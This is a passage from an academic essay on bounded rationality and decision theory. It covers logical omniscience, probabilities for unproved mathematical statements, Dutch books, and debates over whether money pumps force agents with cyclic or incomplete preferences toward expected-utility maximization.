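An ideal agent never has to calculate anything, because it already knows every answer. The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Anyone can say "181 and 457", and the answer follows from arithmetic they already accept, so a coherent agent that wanted the money would say it, but most people can't find the factors in time. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in chess either one side can force a win or both can force a draw, so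 two ideal players who cared only about winning would agree a draw, or one would resign, before the first move.

On the opposing view, examples like these show only that weak agents lack information, not that they are far from Bayesian. An agent that has not calculated a digit of pi is in much the same position as one that has not looked at a tossed coin. It can spread its probability over the answers it can't rule out, and condition on what it learns. A weak agent would then be uncertain about many things that a strong agent knows, but its beliefs could be just as coherent.

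### A bet on a digit

Suppose an agent knows nothing about some remote digit of pi and gives each of the ten possible values a probability of 1/10. It can pay $1 for a ticket that pays $12 if the digit is 7. If it buys the ticket without calculating the digit, its expected gain is 12/10 − 1 = $0.20. If it could learn the digit first, it would buy only if the digit was 7, and its expected gain would be 1/10 × (12 − 1) = $1.10. Knowing the digit is therefore worth $0.90 to the agent. It should calculate the digit if this costs less than $0.90, and otherwise bet without calculating.

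An oil company can use the same reasoning to decide whether to pay for a test well. Savage's problem disappears, at least in this case, once we allow the agent to be uncertain about the digit.

A single bet can also depend on both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and the digit of pi is even. The coin is unrelated to pi and half of the possible digits are even, so the agent assigns winning a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and values the ticket at $0.25. The agent updates by the same rule whether it sees the coin land heads or calculates that the digit is even, and either discovery raises the ticket's value to $0.50.

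Physical evidence can bear on mathematical facts too. If a calculator that gets the parity wrong 1% of the time displays "even", the agent should raise its probability that the digit is even from 0.5 to 0.99. The standard theory assumes the agent is already certain of the digit and so could learn nothing about it from a calculator, which makes it hard for the theory to explain why anyone would buy one.

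The difficulty is that the agent treats 7 as a possible value of the digit, but if the digit is really 4, 7 is impossible. Whether the agent's beliefs are coherent therefore depends on which values count as possible. If all ten count, its ten probabilities are coherent and a bettor can make no arbitrage profit from them. If only the true value counts, a bettor can buy a ticket on it for 0.10 and be sure of receiving 1, an arbitrage profit of 0.90, which is close to the worst possible for the agent.

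### Which possibilities to allow

Ian Hacking gave an early answer in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967). He lets the agent's own knowledge determine which possibilities it has to consider. If the agent doesn't know that the digit isn't 7, it may give 7 a positive probability. This weakens the theory's closure conditions, the rules by which accepting some statements commits an agent to others. Someone may know A and know that A implies B, and still not know B, because they have never put the two together.

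Other proposals keep more of the logic. Haim Gaifman's 2004 proposal applies the probability rules within a limited set of sentences and restricts the deductions that can force two sentences to have equal probabilities. Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal keeps only the logic of "and", "or" and "not", so it treats "The sixth decimal of pi is 2" as a single unanalysed sentence, which can have any probability. But Garber's agent still has to recognise immediately everything that follows from the logic of those three words, however long the sentences are.

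De Finetti worked with previsions, an agent's fair prices for uncertain quantities. An agent that prices a rain ticket and a wind ticket is committed to pricing the pair at the sum of the two prices. It needn't price a ticket that pays only if there is both rain and wind. This spares a weak agent a lot of work, but it doesn't solve the problem about pi. A ticket on a digit of pi pays the same in every state, so only one price for it is coherent.

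Seidenfeld and colleagues object that the relaxed rules, apart from Hacking's, are still too strict, because a real person's blind spots need not match the ones that any of these rules allow. Hacking's proposal is too lenient. If the agent determines what is possible, it is hard to see how coherence still differs from incoherence. The forecaster who gave rain 0.6 and no rain 0.5 might count as coherent if they had never noticed that the two exclude each other.

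The same critics complain that none of these proposals explains how the agent should make decisions. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show why this is hard to explain for an agent whose probabilities can differ between equivalent sentences. Suppose a pianist can press a key with the ring finger of her left hand. "Use the second finger from the left" and "use the fourth finger from the right" describe the same movement. But if she can treat the two sentences differently, they can have different expected utilities, and the theory needs a rule for choosing between them.

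It would be natural to compromise by excusing ignorance of difficult theorems but not of obvious implications. Nobody who understands the word "and" should find "it is sunny and windy" more probable than "it is sunny". Elga and Rayo prove that this compromise fails for any agent with a single set of probabilities. Take a long proof in which each line obviously implies the next. To respect every step, the agent must give each line at least as much probability as the line before:

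q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ).

The last line must then be at least as probable as the first, even if the first does not obviously imply the last. So an agent that respects all the obvious implications also respects every implication that a chain of obvious steps can reach.

Allowing small errors does not help much. Suppose the agent's probability drops by 0.01 at each of sixty steps, from 0.90 to 0.30. The arbitrage profit is only 0.005 if a tester asks about neighbouring lines, but 0.30 if the tester asks about the first and last. A weak agent could therefore seem nearly coherent on every obvious question and still be badly incoherent overall.

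### A helper who hides the question

The statistician I. J. Good suggested keeping the agent's beliefs coherent by disguising the mathematical question as a physical one. Seidenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a statistician who knows pi only as far as 3.14159 and wants the next digit. She also knows that if a square's four corners lie on a circle, a random point inside the circle lands in the square with probability 2/π. With five decimals of pi, she can be sure only that this probability begins 0.6366. She can't tell whether 0.63662 is a good price for a bet on the square, even though the bet concerns her own probability.

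Good introduces a helper, the "Statistician's Stooge", who picks random points in the circle and tells the statistician only whether each one landed in a certain region, not that the region is the square. The statistician treats the frequency of hits as an unknown, like the bias of a bent coin, and starts with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After 10¹⁶ points, she is more than 99.9% sure that the frequency lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The helper, who knows that the frequency is 2/π, can work out from this that the sixth decimal of pi is almost certainly 2.

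The statistician's beliefs are coherent throughout, but only because she doesn't use the fact that the region is the inscribed square, which a good Bayesian would use. It is also unclear how she could tell the helper which disguise to use, since she would have to state exactly what she does and doesn't know about pi. The method also takes a lot of work, since it needs ten quadrillion random points to find one digit.

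Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to accept that the agent is incoherent and measure how incoherent it is. Their rate of incoherence divides a bettor's sure gain by a measure of what is at risk. One version divides by the size of the stakes, as the arbitrage profit does. If an agent gives "the digit is 7" a probability of 1/10, its rate on that statement alone is 0.1 if the digit isn't 7 and 0.9 if it is.

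They also show that an incoherent agent can have good reason to follow Bayes' rule. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and the agent gives each a probability of 0.3, so its probabilities add up to 0.9 instead of 1. Someone asks it to price a bet on the third event against the first, with the money returned if the second happens. The usual formula for conditional probability gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5. At this price, the agent avoids increasing the rate at which a bettor can make it lose.

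A second result concerns an agent that starts with incoherent beliefs about an unknown frequency. Suppose it gives some weight to every possible value and has coherent expectations about the data each value would produce. As it applies Bayes' rule to more and more random draws, its beliefs almost surely converge on the true frequency, and its rate of incoherence falls to zero. In the pi example, the agent can learn this way even though it knows that the region is the inscribed square.

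These results support the claim that weak agents can reason in a Bayesian way, but such agents start out incoherent and become less so as they process more data. The results therefore fit the view that coherence comes with capability at least as well as they fit the opposing view.

### Agents that cannot bring everything to mind

Elga and Rayo begin their own proposal with a story. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds. Watson then learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. Surely it is rational for him to look at it, but according to the standard theory he is already certain of the answer, so even the slight effort of looking would be irrational.

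Elga and Rayo's solution is to drop the assumption that an agent has a single set of probabilities. Someone doing a crossword may stare at four blanks followed by "MT" and think of nothing, although they can spell "dreamt" and would immediately agree that it ends in those letters. The information is available to them for some purposes but not others. Elga and Rayo represent such a person by an "access table", which lists types of situation and gives a separate, coherent set of probabilities for each. The solution has a high probability in the row where "dreamt" is in mind and a low probability in the row where it isn't. The person should maximize expected utility using the row for their current situation. If the table has only one row, this is the standard theory.

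The table also avoids the problem of long proofs. A competent agent's probabilities must be consistent with the obvious implications among the sentences it is attending to, but no row has to contain every step of a proof at once. Gottlob Frege, for instance, understood the rules of his logical system but didn't see that they led to a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902.

In this model, an agent thinks by attending to new sentences and conditioning on what becomes obvious. Suppose Moriarty offers Watson, for £5, a bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence simplifies to "it is sunny, it is windy, and it is not both", so it can't be true. Watson can't see this at first, and the bet looks good to him if he gives the sentence a probability above 1/20. But he can also stop to examine the sentence part by part, and each step rules out some of the possibilities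 he had allowed. By the end, the sentence has a probability of zero in every row, and he declines the bet.

Watson chooses what to think about by expected utility, just as the agent in the pi example decides whether to calculate. Thinking about a part of the sentence he hasn't examined is more likely to save him £5 than thinking about a pleasant childhood memory. But working out whether to think also takes thought, as does working out whether to do that, and so on. Elga and Rayo accept that at some point an agent simply has to choose.

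Even this model can require a lot of a weak agent. In an example that Elga and Rayo credit to Sinan Dogramaci, a poker player correctly assigns probabilities of 4/52 to the next card being an ace, 13/52 to it being a heart, and 1/52 to it being the ace of hearts. A simple version of the model then requires the player to assign exactly 16/52 to "an ace or a heart", though many sensible players would get this wrong.

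A deeper worry is how a coherent row can give a contradiction a probability above zero. Elga and Rayo answer that Watson is uncertain about which situations make the *sentence* true, which depends on what its words mean. Critics may object that this turns ignorance of mathematics into ignorance of language. Elga and Rayo reply that a belief is a pattern across the whole table, and that mathematical beliefs show up mainly in how people use language. It isn't clear how this reply would extend to an animal or simple program that has no language.

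In the model, each of Watson's choices is Bayesian, but Watson as a whole need not be, because no single set of probabilities fits everything he does. Suppose the crossword solver sells, for 0.20, a ticket that pays 1 if English has a six-letter word ending in "MT". The buyer then mentions "dreamt" and sells the ticket back for 0.99. A solver who remembers the word, as agents in the model do, can lose money this way only once, but a forgetful solver could lose it repeatedly. Elga and Rayo add that a fuller model could give each row its own values as well as its own probabilities, so the agent's preferences could also change with the situation.

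### The unnoticed implication

A Dutch book can test whether an agent that misses an implication is incoherent. Suppose a machine draws a whole number from a pool. Let A be the statement that the number is a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and let B be the statement that it is the sum of two squares. A implies B by a theorem of Fermat's. For example, the prime 13 equals 2² + 3². The agent has never come across this theorem, and from what it knows about the pool, it gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5.

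A bettor who knows the theorem sells the agent a ticket on A for 0.60 and buys a ticket on B from it for 0.50. Each ticket pays 1 if its statement is true.

| What is true | Bettor pays on A | Bettor receives on B | Bettor's gain, including the 0.10 taken at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | −0.90 |

The last row is impossible, so the bettor gains at least 0.10, or 0.05 per unit staked. A bettor could make the same arbitrage profit against the forecaster who gave rain 0.6 and no rain 0.5.

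One defense of the agent is that the bettor knew more. If one of three boxes contains a prize and the bettor has looked inside, she can take money from people who haven't, but we wouldn't call them incoherent. Knowing Fermat's theorem gives her the same kind of advantage. The agent isn't accepting a sure loss, because as far as it can tell, the last row is possible and has a probability of at least 0.1.

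One objection is that the agent could in principle have avoided its loss by working out Fermat's theorem, whereas no amount of thinking would reveal what is in a closed box. Another is that if missing an implication is always an excuse, it also excuses the rain forecaster.

We can't tell from the agent's bets whether its logic or its probabilities are faulty. *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2020) illustrates this with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice, and 85% of them ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller". Suppose one participant gives the first statement a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/4. We can say that this person's probabilities are sound but their logic is faulty, because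 they allow for a situation in which Linda is a feminist bank teller but not a bank teller. We can also say that their logic is sound but their probabilities are faulty, because they make part of a set more probable than the whole. Both descriptions fit the participant's answers, and Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that a large class of behaviour can be described in either way.

They also describe a mistake that a fully coherent agent could make. In an experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa, a participant and two computers voted on whether a ball was red or blue, and the participant won $2 if the majority was right. The computers could see the ball. Both voted red if it was red, but if it was blue, each voted blue only some of the time. The participant's vote mattered only if the computers disagreed, which happened only if the ball was blue. Voting blue was therefore never worse than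 voting red, yet about 80% of participants often voted red, even after forty rounds. Someone who understood the odds of each colour, but missed the link between a decisive vote and a blue ball, could make this mistake with beliefs that obey every probability axiom.

A weak agent can partly protect itself without discovering the implications it has missed. It can treat a bettor's eagerness as evidence that the bettor knows something, and stop trading with anyone who keeps winning. It can also quote separate prices for buying and selling, an approach that Seidenfeld and colleagues adopt. If the agent in the Fermat example pays no more than 0.45 for a ticket on A and demands at least 0.55 for a ticket on B, the bettor has to pay 0.10 to make the same two trades, and she loses that 0.10 if A and B are both true or both false. But the agent also has to turn down some bets that would have been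 good for it.

Whether weak agents count as coherent therefore depends largely on which implications we hold them to. Even a very weak agent can be perfectly coherent if we count only the implications it has recognized, though this takes almost no ability if it recognizes very few. If we count every mathematical truth, strong agents fail too. A computer that knows a trillion digits of pi and gives each value of the next digit 1/10 can be exploited for an arbitrage profit of 0.90 on that digit, and so can a schoolchild who is equally unsure of the sixth decimal. Strong agents do better on a fixed list of questions, but if the questions are mathematical, this mostly reflects how many answers they know.

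Coherence relative to recognized implications still rules out some real faults, such as judging "sunny and windy" more probable than "sunny" while considering both. But it leaves a weak agent very free in its opinions. The agent could assign probability 0.99 to the remote digit of pi being 7 and be perfectly coherent by this standard. The obvious symmetry among the ten digits is at least a reason to assign each 1/10, but most unproved statements have no comparable symmetry.

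This standard also doesn't settle how opinions should change with further thought. Yudkowsky's program for judging mathematical statements became more confident when a question led it to notice a lemma. At each moment, its probabilities could have respected every implication it had noticed, yet a bettor who foresaw the change could still have made a sure profit. Watson avoids this problem because his table already contains probabilities for everything he might notice, but that is a lot to require of an agent with little computation. An agent without such a table needs some other rule for how much more to believe a conjecture after checking its first million cases. Logical induction, an algorithm for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, is an attempt to provide one.

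## The case that money pumps do not force expected utility

The view that coherence comes with capability relies on money pumps to push capable agents towards the VNM axioms. Philosophers usually use money pumps to argue that incoherent preferences are irrational, by describing a possible series of offers that would exploit an agent with those preferences. This does not show that the agent will become coherent. It might never receive such offers, and it might keep its preferences even if they are irrational.

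The fullest defence of the pumps is Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which argues that rationality requires all four VNM axioms. It gives pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, and something close to a pump against those that violate continuity. In each pump, the agent knows every offer in advance and still pays for something it could have kept for free. This matters because a rational agent can also lose money to someone who knows more than it does.

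### Cycles and resolute choice

Someone who thinks ahead can escape the simplest pump. The pizza customer holds a slice of mushroom and prefers pineapple to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. If the customer knows that the seller will offer pineapple, then onion, then mushroom again for a cent, they can use backward induction, working out the last choice first. If they were holding onion, they would pay the cent for mushroom. Accepting the onion would therefore leave them with mushroom and one cent less, and they would rather have pineapple. So they take the pineapple, refuse the onion and keep their money.

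Gustafsson blocks this escape by changing the offers. The seller first offers to go away for a cent. If the customer refuses, the seller will offer to swap the mushroom for onion, and if they refuse that too, to swap it for pineapple. The customer would accept the last offer, so the middle offer is a choice between onion and pineapple, and they would take the onion. The first offer is therefore a choice between onion and keeping the mushroom for a cent, so they pay the cent, even though they could have kept the mushroom for nothing by refusing every offer. If small changes in money don't affect their preferences, a longer series of offers can make them pay more than $1,000,000 at the start.

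Some money pumps require the customer to predict what they would do after making a mistake, when they would have little reason to trust their own judgment. This one works even if the customer would lose that trust. But it assumes that getting an option the customer strictly prefers is always worth some small payment, and that each choice should depend only on what the customer can still get.

An agent that rejects the second assumption can use resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. The customer plans to refuse everything, does so, and still has the mushroom and the cent.

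Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as replies to the pumps. In the simplest, the customer refuses the pineapple while still preferring it, which Gustafsson considers irrational. In another, adopting the plan changes the customer's preferences so that they like mushroom best. This saves the cent, but only by removing the cycle, which suggests that the original preferences were at fault. In a third, the customer becomes unable to depart from the plan. Gustafsson replies that the original problem did not include the option of binding oneself, and that doing so might cost more than it saves.

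These replies have some force as arguments about rationality, but they matter less for predicting what machines will do. A self-modifying program of the kind Omohundro described might well be able to bind itself, and could then avoid the loss either by repairing its preferences or by committing to a plan. The money pump does not determine which. A program that commits to a plan is still not an expected-utility maximizer, because it keeps the mushroom while following its plan but would swap mushroom for pineapple if it got the offer with no plan in place.

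### From no cycles to transitivity

Forbidding cycles of strict preferences is weaker than requiring transitivity. In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so is indifferent within each pair. But the drinker can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. These preferences are not transitive, but they contain no cycle of strict preferences for a seller to exploit.

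Gustafsson uses gambles to turn them into a cycle. We can picture three coffee machines, each pouring a cup that depends on where a coloured wheel stops.

| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Machine 2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Machine 3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

Machine 1 is better than machine 2 if the wheel stops at red, and just as good otherwise. Likewise, machine 2 is better than machine 3 on blue, and machine 3 is better than machine 1 on white. A drinker who always prefers a machine that is sometimes better and never worse therefore has a cycle of strict preferences that a seller can exploit. But the drinker could reject this rule. If the three colours are equally likely, every machine offers the same chance of each cup, which seems a good reason to be indifferent between them.

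The argument for transitivity also relies on completeness. An agent can prefer A to B and B to C without having any preference between A and C, and Gustafsson needs the completeness axiom to rule this out.

### Independence and past risks

Foresight also helps in the Arbital essay's switch example, where an agent paid a cent to move a switch from A to B, then paid another to move it back after the first die came up 9. An agent that thinks ahead will not pay the first cent, because it foresees that it would move the switch back in the only case where the setting matters. It leaves the switch at A and loses no money, though it ends up with the gamble it likes less.

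Gustafsson's pump for independence works on this agent too. Suppose the switch starts at B, the setting that the agent prefers before the roll. The agent knows that it would move the switch to A if the first die came up 9. Leaving the switch unlocked therefore amounts to choosing A, so the agent will pay a cent to lock it at B. It could have had the same gamble for free by never moving the switch.

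A resolute agent leaves the switch at B whatever the first die shows. The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that such an agent need not be acting against its own preferences. An agent that violates independence cares about a gamble as a whole, so the risks it has run can still matter to it once they are over. In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin for the treat than simply give it to either child. The child who loses asks for another toss, pointing out that the mother still prefers tossing to giving. The mother refuses because that child has already had a fair chance. Similarly, the agent with the switch may see a certain million that comes after a 90% risk of nothing as different from a certain million offered with no risk beforehand, in which case it does not want to move the switch back.

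Gustafsson objects to preferences that depend on the past in this way. At the later choice, what the agent might have had is a sunk cost, and caring about it for its own sake seems irrational. There also has to be some limit on what counts as a different outcome, or even Shah's twitching robot would be rational. But the mother's reason is a good one, so the limit can't exclude the past altogether. It is harder to say whether a gambler has an equally good reason.

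The agent with the switch reverses its preference outright, and Gustafsson's pump against outright reversals doesn't assume completeness. A longer pump works against people who prefer known odds. For example, if an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The VNM theorem requires a stronger form of independence, which also rules out agents that prefer A to B but become indifferent when both are mixed with the same chance of C. Gustafsson has to assume completeness and transitivity to defend this form.

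### Continuity

Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but would not accept even the smallest risk of death for the second candy bar. This violates continuity, and Gustafsson admits that no proper pump exploits it. Such a person would pay a fixed sum, say a cent, to remove a risk of death, whether the risk is 10% or one in a billion. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, but the payment is not a sure loss because it buys a lower risk of death.

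Bales doubts that advanced AI would avoid this kind of payment. A system designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and would then pay some finite price to remove any chance of it. A swindler who demanded £100 to prevent such suffering would probably still fail, because the system would consider whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere. Theorists have also modelled agents that satisfy the other axioms but not continuity, so an agent can have orderly preferences without it.

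### Gaps in preference

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, the strong form of independence and continuity all assume completeness, so the case for expected utility depends largely on whether a money pump can establish completeness. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that incomplete preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life, and argue for revising decision theory so that it can advise people who have them.

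Suppose an agent owns a painting, A, can trade it for a box of family letters, B, and has no preference between them. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to one option or removing a dollar from it would make the agent prefer one to the other. If it has a preferential gap, a dollar may make no difference. For example, it may prefer A to A−, the painting minus a dollar, but have no preference between A− and B.

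A gap in an agent's preferences is different from a comparison it has not yet made. Gustafsson points out that a calculator stores a method for working out sums, not every sum, and that completeness likewise requires only a method for comparing options. A weak agent with little memory could therefore have complete preferences. But some of its gaps might come from imprecise judgment, and more computation could close them.

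To exploit the gap, someone offers to trade A for B, and then B for A−. The agent has no preference against either trade, but together they cost it a dollar. It could also refuse either one, so the exploiter might end up only swapping the letters for the painting.

Elliott Thornley proposes a rule that keeps the agent from being money-pumped, which is never to choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent may keep B but may not take A−. Since it has no preference between B and A−, following the rule does not require it to act against its preferences.

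Thornley also proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against a strict preference, if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. It would have turned down A only if at least one of these was not worse than A. The rule could conflict with its preferences only if it preferred B to C, but B was worse than A and C was not. Transitivity rules this out, because if C is worse than B and B is worse than A, then C is also worse than A.

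Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump for careful agents. The agent starts with A and receives up to four offers, of which it can accept only one:

1. A−, the painting minus a dollar.
2. A−−, the painting minus two dollars.
3. B, the letters.
4. B−, the letters minus a dollar.

If the agent reached the last offer, it might keep A or take B−, since it has no preference between them. Refusing B at the third offer therefore risks ending up with B−, with no chance of anything it prefers to B, so a careful agent would take B. At the second offer, then, it would be choosing between A−− and B, and since it has no preference between those either, it might take A−−. Refusing the first offer therefore risks A−− instead of A−, with no chance, by this reasoning, of anything it prefers to A−. The careful agent pays a dollar at the first offer, though it could have kept A for nothing.

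Thornley's rule removes both risks. An agent following it will not take B− after turning down B, or A−− after turning down A−. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to A or B. Neither is worse than A−, and A is better, so the agent has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson considers a similar policy, following a plan unless one prefers to depart from it, and argues that rationality cannot require it because B is no longer available by the last offer, so the agent no longer has its reason to avoid B−. This shows at most that a rational agent *may* break the rule, not that any agent will. An agent that wants to keep its dollar has an obvious reason to follow the rule.

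### Whether the gaps last

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal version of this defence. Petersen's agent takes the plans it finds acceptable now, rules out any that was strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point, and chooses any plan that remains. Its preferences need not be transitive, but they must not contain a loop in which every option is at least as good as the next and one is strictly better. Petersen proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when chance events affect what happens. The proofs cover agents that use backward induction and agents that pick the best-looking plan at each step without predicting their own later choices. For the second kind, the probabilities of events must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

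Thornley hopes to use preference gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down, so it matters whether the gaps last. Petersen argues that following a plan does not close them, giving the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay all along. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth objects that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as though its preferences were complete.

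The two mostly agree about what the agent will do. If it foresees every offer, it may behave like an expected-utility maximizer throughout a single series of offers, and the difference shows only when offers surprise it. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses to trade A for B plus a dollar. An agent with complete preferences that expected each offer to be the last would make the first two trades only if it was indifferent between A and B, and it would then accept the third trade too.

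Surprises can also make an agent with gaps in its preferences behave more like one with complete preferences, because it may have to avoid options that are worse than ones it turned down earlier. Petersen proves a limit to this effect in worlds without chance events. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare two options only if they belong to the same group. Then, however many new offers arrive, the agent's choice stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups.

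### Committees that sign contracts

Wentworth argued in 2019 that an agent with incomplete preferences is like a committee. Each member maximizes utility, and the committee trades only if every member agrees. Nobody can exploit such a committee, but no single utility function describes it. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell took back part of this argument because they had found a way for the committee to do better. In their example, David and John share a pizza, and a series of random offers lets them swap it for another. Their utilities are as follows:

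| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They would both gain from a contract in which John gives up the first veto and David the second. Together they would then have a complete ranking of the toppings: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. To keep the deal fair, they can randomize whether each veto ends, with probabilities that leave the expected amount of anchovy unchanged. Overall, the deal replaces some mushroom with pepperoni, which they both prefer.

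Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them. They acknowledge that David and John, in their example, ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. The example also assumes that David and John agree about which offers are likely.

Thornley replies that the loss comes from this short-sightedness, not from the gap. If David and John expect an offer of pepperoni, they can accept anchovy first to get it. Thornley therefore extends the rule to plans, so that the committee rejects any plan if another available plan is at least as good by every member's utilities and better by at least one member's. A committee that follows this rule has nothing to gain from the contract. Wentworth answers that even a far-sighted committee may not know which offers will come.

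An agent that treats uncertain offers as gambles needs a way to compare them. Thornley shows that one plausible rule creates a cycle of preferences. The rule is to prefer one option to another if it might turn out better and would otherwise turn out incomparable, since choosing it can't leave the agent with anything worse. Let A+ and B+ be the painting and the letters with a dollar added. Under this rule, the agent prefers B to a coin flip that gives B− on heads and A+ on tails. It prefers that coin flip to A, and A to a second coin flip that gives A− on heads and B+ on tails. It also prefers the second coin flip to B, which completes the cycle.

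Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend a different constraint in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the painting and which the letters, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. But the left box offers the same chances of the painting or the letters as the right box, plus a dollar either way. Francis and Gustafsson argue that in cases like this the agent is rationally required to prefer the left box. This limits how an agent with gaps may choose under uncertainty, but the agent can still have a gap between the painting and the letters. Thornley's agent can satisfy the constraint, because the left box has a higher expected utility by every member's utilities.

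Thornley denies that money pumps force agents to close their preferential gaps, but he also sees little to stop them from doing so. An agent that prefers *x* to *y* has a reason to protect that preference, because losing it would lead to choices it now considers worse. If the agent instead has a gap between *x* and *y* and later comes to prefer *x*, its new choices will not be worse by its current preferences. The designer of a short-sighted agent might also want to complete its preferences if some series of offers are more likely than others.

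### The complete class theorem

Yudkowsky's reply to Thornley relies on the complete class theorem from statistics. The theorem concerns policies, which are plans for how to act given what one observes. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. According to the theorem, every undominated policy maximizes expected utility under some assignment of probabilities to the states.

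For example, the walker gets a utility of 6 from taking the umbrella, whether or not it rains. Leaving it gives 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather. Suppose the walker also has a leaky raincoat, which gives 2 in rain and 7 in dry weather. Tossing a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella gives an average of 3 in rain and 8 in dry weather, which dominates the raincoat, so the raincoat is not the best choice at any probability of rain. Taking the umbrella is best if the probability of rain is at least 0.4, and leaving it is best if the probability is at most 0.4. So a walker who avoids dominated policies acts as if they assigned some probability to rain.

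But the example and the theorem both start with utilities. The theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, so it can't show that agents must have such preferences. Yudkowsky proposed to fill this gap with money pumps. An agent with cyclic preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the good it started with. If it has no preference between two goods, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a cycle.

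Thornley answers that the first pump rules out cycles but doesn't establish transitivity. Take an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. An exploiter might offer it a choice between A and C, hoping it will take C and then pay a penny to trade up to B and another to trade up to A. An agent with foresight sees that if it takes C, it will end up with A but be two pennies poorer, so it takes A at the start. In the second pump, an agent that follows Thornley's rule may accept some swaps, but it will refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down.

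Thornley is right that the theorem alone does not rule out incomplete preferences. It does support the narrower conclusion that an agent acts as if it had probabilistic beliefs when it already has a utility for every outcome, is free to randomize and never chooses a dominated policy.

### Whether capable agents would avoid exploitation

Even if a money pump can exploit agents that violate an axiom, some capable agents may still violate it. Bales gives the example of company boards, which face fierce competition but often decide by majority vote. Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even though each member's preferences can be transitive. Presumably such cycles rarely do much harm, or majority voting has benefits that make up for them.

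Bales argues that protection from money pumps is less valuable than it seems, because there are many other ways to exploit an agent. Even if an agent's preferences are perfectly coherent, fraudsters can give it false information, governments can threaten it, and investors can profit from knowing more than it does about the stock market. The effort that goes into making an AI's preferences coherent could instead go into teaching it about finance.

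Removing a cycle from an agent's preferences can also lead to outcomes that are worse by the agent's own standards. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and designs a successor that has the first two preferences but prefers A to C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, even though the original AI prefers C. This matters to the original AI only if it cares about what happens and not just about what it gets itself. An AI that does care has some reason to keep the cycle, which Omohundro's account of self-improvement leaves out.

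Bales concludes only that the threat of exploitation will probably push advanced AI closer to maximizing expected utility than it would otherwise be, especially in situations it is likely to meet. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour, but leaves the question open.

The literature makes a good case that cyclic preferences are exploitable in some possible situation, at least for agents that ignore the past when they choose. Whether the preferences are also irrational depends on whether agents *ought* to ignore the past. The case that they ought to is strongest for cycles and weaker for independence and completeness, where sticking to a plan need not mean acting against any preference. Gustafsson does not predict that capable agents will become coherent, and says the argument against cycles is not meant to show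 that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to do harm.

Money pumps alone don't support that prediction, because most ways to escape them require abilities that capable agents are more likely to have. An agent has to foresee offers, remember what it has turned down, or keep to a plan. A weak agent that judges each trade separately can do none of these, so it will lose money to the simplest pump if its preferences are cyclic and it meets an exploiter. A stronger agent can protect itself by becoming coherent or by planning around its incoherent preferences.

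## The case that simpler agents are the more coherent ones

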